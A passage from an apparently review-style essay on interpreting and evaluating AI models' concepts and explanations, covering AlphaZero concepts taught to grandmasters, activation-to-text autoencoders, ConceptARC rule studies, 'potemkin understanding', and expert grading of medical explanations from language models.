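v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

The concept is then at least as strong at each step of the chosen plan as at the same step of the inferior one. If the plan works by avoiding something, the inequality reverses. Many vectors satisfy the condition, so Schut and colleagues chose the nonzero vector whose entries have the smallest total size. They narrowed the choice further by adding inferior lines that branched off later in the plan.

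They first checked the method on concepts that players already know. In an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), vectors for familiar strategic themes satisfied the condition on about 92% of new examples. Strengthening such a vector in AlphaZero's activations could also improve its moves on puzzles with that theme, so these vectors affected its play. These results support the method, but they are only indirect evidence that AlphaZero uses any particular new concept.

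To find unfamiliar concepts, Schut and colleagues used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve knowledge that AlphaZero acquired late in training. The search produced many candidate concepts, which then had to pass two filters.

**Teachability.** The researchers collected other positions to which each candidate's vector applied. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest, and trained a comparison student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

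To test whether each concept was novel, Schut and colleagues recorded activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They tried to rebuild each concept's vector from the main directions in each set, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

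The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with the games people have played, which don't reflect everything people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get the chance to use it, or may avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent.

### What four grandmasters learned

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held a world title of some kind. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles without help. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, with no names or descriptions of the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The results don't identify individual players.

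| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published table gives the fourth gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16. The players' combined score rose from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

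One concept combined quiet improvements in piece placement with tactical threats. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the protection around Black's king, so White could later sacrifice the queen for long-term gain. The grandmaster called the provocation "clever" and improved from 0 out of 4 on this concept to 2 out of 4. Another concept favours gaining space over winning back a lost pawn. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept before the lesson but rejected the right move in one afterwards.

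Four players and about a hundred answers provide very little evidence. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. With eight gains, three ties and two losses averaging 0.85, the standard error must be at least 0.3 if the concepts are treated as independent. The improvement is still probably more than luck, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the reported error implies. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

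The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Players who had just seen AlphaZero's solutions may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players this strong already look for non-obvious ideas. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions before taking the same final test. The student networks did have such a comparison, and those trained on a concept's positions learned more than those trained on random ones. But the networks trained on random positions also improved, so part of the benefit was general.

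The scores may also understate what the players learned. In the final phase, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then played something else. The study is fairly good evidence that grandmasters can learn something from lines selected in this way, but much weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts used to select them.

### Whether machine concepts need new words

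Schut and colleagues taught by example partly because their method produces no descriptions. They admit that it is not obvious what two puzzles based on the same vector have in common. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that such concepts need new words because people and machines have different concepts, even where they seem to share one. In 2017, for example, researchers found a unit in a language model whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The familiar name can lead people to assume that the unit tracks what they mean by sentiment. A new word such as "sentiment-M" would remind them that the model's concept probably differs from theirs in ways they haven't yet discovered.

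A good new word would also be specific enough to be informative and general enough to be reusable, like "fork" and "pin" in chess. Hewitt and colleagues tried this with a language model by adding words to its vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent them. One word made the model follow instructions about length, another made its answers more varied, and a third stood for the model's own notion of a good answer. The first two show that a new word can control a model, but they stand for human concepts that already have names. Only the third tests the more interesting claim that a word can help people understand a machine's concept.

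Hewitt and colleagues answer several objections, including the prediction that the gap will close by itself as models improve. They reply that it will widen again once machines surpass people. AlphaZero partly supports the prediction, since it learned many human chess concepts without seeing a human game. The photograph studies described earlier fit the reply better, because as networks became more accurate, their agreement with people rose at first and then fell.

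Others object that existing words are enough if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be true, but defend new words because they are short and combine easily with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat". That argument is sensible, but it supports a weaker claim than the one in their title. It makes new words a convenience, like the terms doctors and chess players have always coined for descriptions that became tiresome to repeat. The grandmasters also discussed AlphaZero's plans in ordinary chess language, explaining which squares a move protected and which of the opponent's moves it prevented. Schut and colleagues also describe in ordinary words what the puzzles for a concept have in common, though they warn that their descriptions may not capture it fully.

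People also have to learn a new word's meaning from examples, and an expert who has seen just a few may take the word to mean something different from the concept in the network.

### Translating activations into text

Recent work has gone the other way and tried to describe activations in ordinary sentences. *LatentQA* trained a language model to answer questions about activations, using examples for which researchers could supply the answers. It therefore depends, like a probe, on what someone can label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, and their method uses two copies of the model under study:

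1. The first copy receives an activation vector h from one layer and writes a description of it, z.
2. The second copy reads only the description and produces an estimate of the activations, ĥ.
3. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to a small error, ‖h − ĥ‖², and adjusts the second copy to make the error smaller.

Preliminary training on text summaries gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4 on a measure that works like r² for a probe, and the full method reached 0.6 to 0.8.

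Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a true description, because the two copies could develop a private code in which words lose their usual meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counter this with the preliminary training and a penalty that keeps the descriptions readable. They also tested whether the words meant what they appeared to. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, the description of its activations already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with related words, and used the second copy to convert the edit into a change in the activations. With a strong enough change, the model stopped ending the rhyme with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, but it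 is good evidence that the description reflected a plan that affected the output.

The descriptions can also point researchers to causes they weren't looking for. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions indicated that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

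The main weakness of these descriptions is that they can contain invented details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Invented details seriously limit comparisons with experts, because a description of an X-ray network could get the theme right and look plausible while being wrong about the most important detail, the lesion.

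*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work, in favour of research that can improve safety within about 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving more tractable. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey adds that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to improve and evaluate tools that inspect activations directly.

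## Whether stated rules capture the intended abstraction

Researchers can also ask a language model for the rule behind its answer. To judge the reply, they need to know which rule an expert would give, which is simplest when the expert designed the problem around one rule. The puzzles in ConceptARC, which Moskvichev and colleagues released in 2023, are designed this way.

### The ConceptARC puzzles

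Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the top and bottom shapes disappear from every grid and the shapes between them stay.

The format comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet created in 2019 to test reasoning with basic ideas such as objects, number and spatial relations. ARC puzzles may combine several ideas, while each ConceptARC puzzle focuses on one of 16, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each idea has ten puzzles with three new grids each, for a total of 480 tasks. The designers meant the tasks to be easy for people.

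An answer is scored as correct only if every cell in the grid is correct, and this score measures the solver's performance. Competence is the ability the test is meant to measure, here forming an abstract rule and applying it. A solver can perform well without this competence if it follows a different rule that happens to produce the right grid. It can also have the competence and still perform badly, for example if it finds the rule but draws the grid wrongly.

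### Sorting the rules of models and people

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave the 480 ConceptARC tasks to OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to return a grid and a rule in words. In the text version, grids were tables of digits from 0 to 9, each standing for a colour. In the image version, they were pictures. The human answers came from online participants in the original ConceptARC study, who saw pictures and drew their grids in an editor.

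The researchers sorted the rules by hand into three classes. A correct-intended rule captures the designers' idea, a correct-unintended rule fits all the demonstrations but relies on something else, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit the demonstrations. When four of the researchers independently sorted the same 192 rules, pairs agreed on 84.8% of them on average.

The rules given for the puzzle about the top and bottom shapes fell into all three classes. One person's rule was to remove only the top and bottom objects, and Claude's was much the same. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fits the demonstrations, but the colour numbers are arbitrary labels. o3's rule, to remove all the smallest shapes, did not fit every demonstration.

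A made-up case shows how Gemini's rule can fit the demonstrations and then fail. Suppose a demonstration has four shapes of equal size, with colours 1, 3, 4 and 2 from top to bottom. Removing the top and bottom shapes removes colours 1 and 2, and Gemini's rule removes the same two. If the colours in the new grid are 3, 1, 2 and 4, the right answer removes the top and bottom shapes, which are now 3 and 4, but Gemini's rule still removes 1 and 2. Gemini's grid was also wrong in the actual puzzle.

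An unintended rule can also produce the right grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to list the least frequent colour numbers in ascending order and pick the second, which happened to be the middle colour.

### Accuracy compared with the rules

The table shows the results when the models could run Python code. The last four columns combine the shares that Beger and colleagues report separately for right and wrong grids, rounded to whole percentages of the 480 tasks.

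| Model and input | Right grid | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 76% | 57% | 29% | 14% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55% | 58% | 15% | 21% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60% | 46% | 22% | 31% | 1% |
| o3, images | 29% | 40% | 19% | 36% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 7% | 14% | 3% | 69% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 6% | 24% | 6% | 68% | 3% |

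With text input, o3 got slightly more grids right than people, who got 73% right. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, as did about 28% of Gemini's and 19% of Claude's. o3 and Gemini therefore looked more competent when judged by accuracy than by their rules. This wasn't true of Claude, which often stated the intended rule and then produced a wrong grid. o3 was about 20 percentage points more accurate than Claude, but the two stated the intended rule equally often.

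People gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 7% of their correct grids. That figure is probably too low, because the rules for another 19% were missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving those out raises it to 9%. If all of them had been unintended, it would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but the true gap between people and models could be somewhat smaller than the headline gap. The original study also kept no rules for people's incorrect grids, so there is no human figure to compare with the table's rule columns.

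With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misread the size of the grid, the position of a shape or a colour. The researchers found such errors in 49% of o3's answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Without Python, o3 got only 5.6% of the image grids right. Python probably helped by letting o3 read the grid with image-processing software. Accuracy with images thus understated the models' competence, although their rules were still much worse than with text. Some of those bad rules may have come from misread grids.

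### What the unintended rules relied on

Some unintended rules used the order of the colour numbers, as Gemini's did. Others replaced the intended concept with a feature that correlated with it in the demonstrations. In a puzzle about which shape lies at the bottom of a stack, Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its own bounding box. An X-ray network that relies on a hospital's marker takes the same kind of shortcut. In some puzzles only two answers were plausible, so even an unintended rule would be right about half the time.

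People's rules also more often contained words for objects, such as "shape" or "line", while the models' rules more often contained words for parts of the grid, such as "cell" or "row". The researchers call this result preliminary because they chose the word lists after looking at the rules. The models also read the puzzles as tables of digits, where rows and cells are the natural units, and nobody has tested how people would describe the puzzles in that form.

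### Whether the models followed their stated rules

A stated rule is useful evidence of competence only if it reflects how the model produced its grid. Beger and colleagues found that the grid followed from the stated rule in 92% to 98% of the cases they could judge. Such a match is stronger evidence that the model used the rule when both the rule and the grid are wrong, because several rules can produce a correct grid, but a wrong rule and a wrong grid would rarely match by chance. o3's rules fitted 98% of its text grids, so they must have fitted the great majority of its wrong ones.

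This falls short of the faithfulness test that Jacovi and Goldberg recommend, which requires changing the input. A model could produce a grid in some other way and then write a rule that fits it. Researchers could test for this by changing the colours so that the stated rule and the intended rule produce different grids.

The rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the tasks, the rule fell in the same class all three times on only 54% to 56% of them. The overall share of rules in each class hardly changed, so the shares describe a model's general behavior fairly well, but a single stated rule is a poor guide to how the model would treat the same task again.

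### The human standard in this study

The people in this comparison were not experts. That hardly matters for concepts such as "top" and "inside", which nearly every adult has mastered. But experienced puzzle solvers might well get more than 73% of the grids right, so o3's small lead over the participants doesn't show that it outperforms people who are good at such puzzles. The results also don't carry over to concepts that take years of training to learn, such as the signs of disease that radiologists look for.

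The rules are judged by whether they match what the puzzle designers intended. A rule that fits every demonstration is still a legitimate solution to the puzzle as posed, and Beger and colleagues stress that "unintended" does not mean wrong. The standard isn't arbitrary, since 91% of the classifiable rules people gave for correct grids matched it. An unintended rule matters most when someone relies on it in new cases. Claude's bounding-box rule would have worked on the other test grids of its puzzle, and would fail only on a stack where the bottom shape was dense. Whether that counts as missing the concept depends on which cases the rule is supposed to cover.

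### Newer models and 1,600 new tasks

o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have all been superseded, and their shares of intended rules may no longer be typical. Beger and colleagues ran one small test on a later model, GPT-5.2. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?", which leaves every puzzle's rule unchanged. On a public set of ARC puzzles, average accuracy over two runs fell from 79% to 65%, and on a harder set it fell from 23% to 15%. They conclude that the model had become too closely fitted to the digits through training on ARC puzzles. Unfamiliar symbols may also simply be harder to read as a grid. Most of the solutions on the easier set survived the change, so they can't have depended on number order.

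Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built a program that generates new tasks from three parts: a layout of shapes, a selector that determines which shapes change, and an action that changes them. They produced 100 tasks for each of the 16 concepts, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. They checked all 1,600 by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. An independent annotator then identified the intended concept in 96.75% of the tasks.

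They tested only open-weight models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It did well on "center" (83%) and badly on "order" (40%), "same and different" (36%) and "count" (33%). It solved at least one of the ten grids on 93% of tasks but all ten on only 23%. At least one model got each of the ten grids right on 69% of tasks, so most tasks were solvable.

A model that solves some grids and fails others may have found a rule that works only in certain cases, or it may have the right rule but make mistakes applying it. A solver that knew every rule and drew 90% of grids correctly would complete all ten only about 35% of the time. Mondorf and colleagues did not collect stated rules or test people, so their results can't separate the two explanations. The 23% figure shows that the model was unreliable, but the model probably found the intended rule more often than that.

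Another of their results supports the first explanation, at least for a different kind of network. They trained a small network called VARC on the puzzles from scratch. It solved all ten grids on 2% of tasks when trained with three demonstrations per task, and on 58% when trained with 24. Three demonstrations apparently left it with partial rules that further demonstrations corrected.

### Grouping puzzles by operation

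Mondorf and colleagues also examined the activations in Qwen3.5-27B just after it read the third demonstration. To reduce the influence of particular grids, they averaged each task's activations over eight sets of demonstrations. They then measured which tasks had similar representations. The score for operations is how often two tasks that share an operation, such as recolouring shapes, are closer to each other than to a third task with a different operation, such as removing shapes. Chance is 50%.

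Tasks with similar layouts were closest together in the early layers, and tasks with the same operation were closest together in later ones. At the layer where grouping by operation was strongest, the score was 73.4% for the operation, 64.5% for the benchmark's concept, 62.5% for the layout and 57.7% for the selector. The representations therefore grouped tasks partly by the designers' concepts, but more strongly by operations such as recolouring, removing and moving.

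Visual resemblance explains little of this. When the researchers compared only tasks whose grids looked alike, the score for operations was still 71.6%. A score computed from visual features of the grids, without a network, was about 60%.

This can reasonably be called abstraction, because people can name "recolour" and apply it to new cases, and the grouping held across puzzles with different layouts and rules. However, the designers were mainly testing a different abstraction. In a puzzle about "inside and outside", the hard part is working out which shapes to change, which is what the selector specifies. Selectors had the lowest score of the four. The model may still represent them, because the measure compares whole representations and could miss a small but important part. In VARC, the tasks that extended the edges of shapes formed one cluster, and within it those that acted on shapes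 inside a region were separate from those that acted on shapes outside.

Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational, so, as with probes, the model may not use the pattern. They suggest testing this by shifting a task's representation towards another cluster, say from "recolour" to "remove", and checking whether the model then performs the other operation.

### Potemkin understanding

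The ConceptARC studies looked for solvers that gave the right answer for the wrong reason. A model may also state a concept correctly and then fail to use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) named this failure after Potemkin villages, façades that were supposed to hide that there was nothing behind them.

Their argument starts from why exams work for people. An exam covers a tiny part of a subject, but people misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, and a good exam catches them all. Let f be a person's interpretation of a concept, meaning a function that labels every possible example valid or invalid, and let f* be the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S with this property:

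if f is a human interpretation and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who answers every question in a keystone set correctly must have understood the concept, because no human misunderstanding of it would produce all the right answers. But a model that can misunderstand in ways people don't can answer the whole set correctly and still get the concept wrong on other questions. The researchers call this potemkin understanding.

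"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could apply concepts they had defined correctly, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to classify examples, produce new ones and edit existing ones. For concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing examples, and the same share at editing them. They misclassified about 28% of examples, which the paper reports as 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly answered that it didn't rhyme.

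The researchers also asked models to produce examples and, in a separate conversation, to judge them. The models' judgments contradicted their own examples about 11% of the time overall. The rate was about 32% for GPT-4o but under 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, makes several criticisms of the study. The most serious is that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition is not a keystone even for people. The study has no human comparison group that could settle this. Mancoridis and colleagues reply to a similar worry by giving examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they chose those examples to make that point. They also tried a stricter keystone that required several correct classifications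 as well as the definition, and it improved the models' later answers only modestly.

The post also objects to the doubled scale, which does make the classification results look worse at first sight. But its correction goes too far, because it halves the rates for producing and editing examples too, which the study had not doubled. The post criticises the psychology material as well, a set of Reddit posts that three psychologists labelled for biases such as catastrophising. Classification errors were generally highest on this material, and some of them may reflect doubtful labels, since experts can disagree about whether a stranger's post shows a bias.

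The definitions were good but the applications were often poor, so the study is solid evidence that a model can define a concept correctly without being able to use it. The stronger claim that no person would show the same pattern remains untested. People do show the opposite pattern, as Hegdé and Bart's participants did when they used a concept they couldn't explain well.

### Stating a rule and using it in ARC puzzles

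Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied the same idea to 400 public ARC puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Besides solving each puzzle in the usual way, a model had to pass five further tests:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether five pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before" grid.

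The five models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%. Requiring five passes accounts for some of this drop, because a solver with an independent 85% chance on each test would pass all five only 44% of the time. The change in ranking is harder to explain this way. Kimi K2.5 was less accurate than MiniMax M2.5 on the usual task (63% against 73%) but passed all five tests almost twice as often (39% against 21%). On 50 new puzzles that the models could not have seen in training, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time.

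When a model had written a correct program but failed another test, its answer on that test agreed with its own program only 21% of the time. The researchers describe this as direct evidence of a potemkin-like failure. But a low figure is almost guaranteed, because an answer that breaks the true rule will usually conflict with a program that implements it correctly. The comparison does show that the models were not mostly applying a different rule that also fitted the demonstrations.

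Inconsistency between runs probably accounts for much of the rest. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. On 20 puzzles that it had passed, it failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when it took each of the five tests once, and in 20.2% when it took a single test five times. Most of the models also ran with little time to reason, which may have made slips more common. *PotARCin* has no human results on the five tests, so it is unclear how many of these failures a careful person would share.

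## Written reasons from language models against experts' criteria

Each ConceptARC puzzle has one intended rule, so researchers can compare a model's stated rule with it directly. But a doctor who suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, relies on several signs, and another good doctor might mention different ones. Researchers have therefore either scored every explanation against a list of relevant criteria supplied by experts, or asked clinicians to grade explanations one at a time.

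### How T-FIX scores an explanation

Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025), in *T-FIX*, developed a scoring method based on lists of criteria. It measures expert alignment, the share of an explanation's claims that rest on criteria experts consider relevant. Ten experts took part: five in medicine, three in cosmology and two in psychology. The method has five steps:

1. Experts agree on a list of criteria for the task. One criterion for sepsis is that patients over 65 are more likely to deteriorate quickly and to die.
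2. A language model splits the explanation into separate claims and merges any that repeat each other.
3. The same model discards claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help to explain the prediction. These claims score zero but still count towards the total. On average, about 77% of claims pass.
4. For each criterion, the model gathers the related claims and judges how well they match it together: complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0).
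5. Each claim takes the highest score of any group it belongs to, and the explanation's score is the average over all its claims.

As a formula:

score = (1/n) Σ aᵢ, where aᵢ = max sₖ

Here n is the number of claims, sₖ is the score for criterion k, and the maximum covers every criterion that claim i relates to. A claim that relates to none has aᵢ = 0.

Suppose a model predicts sepsis and supports its prediction with five claims. The first two are that the patient has a temperature of 102°F (38.9°C) and a fast heart rate. Together they meet the SIRS criterion, which requires at least two signs from a fixed list, so each scores 1. The third claim, that the patient is "older", scores 0.5 because it gives no number and so only partly matches the age criterion. The fourth, that the patient looks distressed, scores 0 because nothing in the record supports it. The fifth, that the patient arrived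 in the afternoon, is true but irrelevant, so it also scores 0. The explanation's score is the mean, (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.5.

An early version judged each claim separately, until the experts pointed out that a criterion such as SIRS depends on several facts at once. That version also used a scale with steps of 0.1, but nobody could say how a 0.4 differed from a 0.6.

### Results for six models

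Havaldar and colleagues tested six models, accessed in January 2026: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model explained its predictions for 100 examples per task. The table gives the lowest and highest of the six models' averages when they were prompted only for an answer and an explanation.

| Task | Expert alignment | Quality of the predictions |
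|---|---|---|
| Properties of the universe, from a map of matter | 0.74–0.90 | measured by size of error |
| Type of astronomical object, from its brightness over time | 0.63–0.89 | 4–24% right |
| Politeness of a conversation | 0.83–0.89 | measured by size of error |
| Emotion in a Reddit comment | 0.87–0.92 | 27–41% right |
| Safe and unsafe regions in gallbladder surgery | 0.54–0.76 | overlap of 0.01–0.29 |
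| Cardiac arrest, from a heart trace | 0.32–0.68 | 39–68% right |
| Sepsis, from hospital records | 0.36–0.56 | 59–65% right |

Scores were high in cosmology and psychology and generally lower in medicine. For sepsis, only one of the 24 combinations of model and prompt scored above 0.55.

Some of the highest-scoring explanations came with wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scored 0.89 for explaining its classifications of astronomical objects, but only 19% of the classifications were correct. The score measures whether a claim helps to explain the model's prediction, even if the prediction is wrong, so a model can score well by discussing the right features of a light curve and still name the wrong object.

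Havaldar and colleagues also tested whether accuracy correlated with expert alignment within each task, and most of the correlations were weak or not statistically significant. With 100 examples, they had an 86% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 but only about a 50% chance of detecting one of 0.2, so a small link may exist. Even so, accuracy is a poor substitute for reading the explanations.

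More elaborate prompts did not reliably raise scores. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score on gallbladder surgery from 0.54 to 0.63 but lowered GPT-5-mini's from 0.76 to 0.61. Asking a model to question itself often lowered its score, possibly because each doubt it expresses counts as a claim but matches no criterion. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on emotions fell from 0.89 to 0.66.

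The medical explanations may be worse than those in the other fields, but part of the gap may also be due to medicine's stricter criteria. A word such as "please" is enough to meet a criterion for politeness, whereas criteria for sepsis often involve thresholds and combinations of signs.

### Weak points of the score

GPT-5-mini did the scoring, although it was also one of the six models tested. Havaldar and colleagues repeated part of the work with two other scorers and concluded that the rankings were largely consistent. The lowest-ranked models were the same on the cosmology maps. On gallbladder surgery, however, GPT-5.2 ranked last with GPT-5-mini as the scorer, second with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and first with Qwen2.5-VL. The scores also varied widely. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.77 on the maps with one scorer and 0.47 with another, so the meaning of a score such as 0.5 depends on the scorer.

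Study authors trained by the experts checked the scoring on 35 explanations and judged 87% to 94% of the work at each stage correct, giving half credit for partly correct work. They agreed with each other only moderately on two of the three stages (κ of about 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The experts reviewed 10 to 20 examples per task and accepted most of the scores. But the heart specialists noticed that the system had treated 30 as an "advanced age", and the sepsis experts objected that models often listed risk factors, which are not signs that a patient has the disease.

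*CLExEval* (Ajmal, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger reason for caution about model scorers. Four language models graded 142 rare-disease outputs that physicians had given very low marks. Although the graders were given the correct diagnosis, GPT-4o-mini passed 48% of the outputs, and a specialised medical model passed every one for which it returned a valid grade. These graders are small or old, and the scorer in T-FIX has narrower questions to answer, so its error rate is probably much lower. The physicians' marks suggest that graders make such mistakes because a wrong answer can still be well communicated. When the cases contained the least information, GPT-4o-mini's answers still scored 0.88 out of 1 for communication, while their diagnostic precision fell to 0.45.

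The criteria have a similar weakness, because OpenAI's o3 drafted them from a search of the literature. Experts could remove, add or change items, but they left about 90% of the draft unchanged, perhaps because it was good, since the relevant literature is well known. But people who edit a list are less likely to notice what is missing than people who write one, and a list drafted by one language model may favour the points that other language models tend to make.

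Even a list of criteria that experts wrote themselves would be incomplete. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make language models evaluate proposals as particular experts did. Giving a model an expert's stated criteria and reasoning did not always bring its judgements closer to the expert's. Lin and colleagues conclude that expert judgement is partly tacit, which fits Hegdé and Bart's finding that experts could sort embryos better than they could explain how they did it.

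The score also ignores omissions. An explanation that makes a single claim gets a perfect 1 if that claim is relevant, even if a doctor would have expected four more. Omissions matter in diagnosis, where doctors should consider other conditions that could explain the same signs. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* tested this skill separately. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, the models, which included GPT-5 and Grok 4, named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an adequate list of alternatives more than 80% of the time.

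Havaldar and colleagues scored only explanations from models. The most important missing figure is the score a doctor's own explanation would get, which would show how close the models come to doctors. All six models have successors, which may do better.

### Clinicians who graded reasons one at a time

Clinicians who grade each explanation can notice errors that a list of criteria written in advance does not cover. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early study, tested the image-reading version of GPT-4 on 207 questions from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason to one of the listed answers. Nine physicians answered the questions in their own specialties and then graded each part of the model's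 response.

GPT-4 chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the physicians without reference materials and 95.2% with them. But 35.5% of its right answers had a flaw in at least one part of the explanation. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of right answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case the model correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not identify two pictures as showing the same kind of lesion from different angles.

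That share depends on who grades. On 34 questions that a second physician also graded, the two agreed only moderately on the image descriptions (κ = 0.47). Physicians in the specialties that scored highest on the quiz also found the most flaws, so weaker graders may have missed some. Jin and colleagues did not grade any explanations from physicians, so this study also lacks a human benchmark.

Newer models explain their right answers better, at least in text. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Singh and Chandrasekhar (2026) put 203 questions from an American exam for trainee orthopaedic surgeons to GPT-5, which got 78.3% right. A reviewer compared the reasons for 44 of its right answers with the official explanations. Forty-two matched fully, one matched partly and one did not match. The model also had to cite a source for each answer, and 7 of the 44 citations (15.9%) were invented or did not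 support the claim. Only one reviewer graded the reasons, on a three-point scale, so subtler flaws could have gone unnoticed.

For medical images, the results varied widely between models. In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (Miki, Hirano and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists rated how well models described the image findings for 94 exam questions, without knowing which model had written each response. Gemini 3 Pro got 11 questions wrong, but 13 of its descriptions received low ratings. Even if all 11 wrong answers had low-rated descriptions, at least 2 of its 83 right answers did too. The same calculation gives at least 8 of 75 right answers for Claude Opus 4.5 and at least 15 of 75 for GPT-5.1.

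| Study and model | Right answers with flawed reasons |
|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues: GPT-4 with vision | 35.5% |
| Singh and Chandrasekhar: GPT-5, reasoning | 4.5% |
| Singh and Chandrasekhar: GPT-5, citations | 15.9% |
| Miki and colleagues: Gemini 3 Pro, image findings | at least 2% |
| Miki and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.5, image findings | at least 11% |
| Miki and colleagues: GPT-5.1, image findings | at least 20% |

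The studies used different questions and grading rules, so the table can't show exactly how much models have improved. It does suggest that models recite medical reasoning more reliably than they describe images. One of the Japanese questions showed a pregnant woman's ovarian cyst with a suspicious lump in its wall. All the models correctly called the cyst harmless, but GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 never mentioned the lump, and GPT-5.1 placed the cyst on the wrong side. Gemini 3 Pro described the lump's smooth edge and other reassuring signs, much as a careful radiologist would. Two of five newly qualified radiologists got this question wrong.

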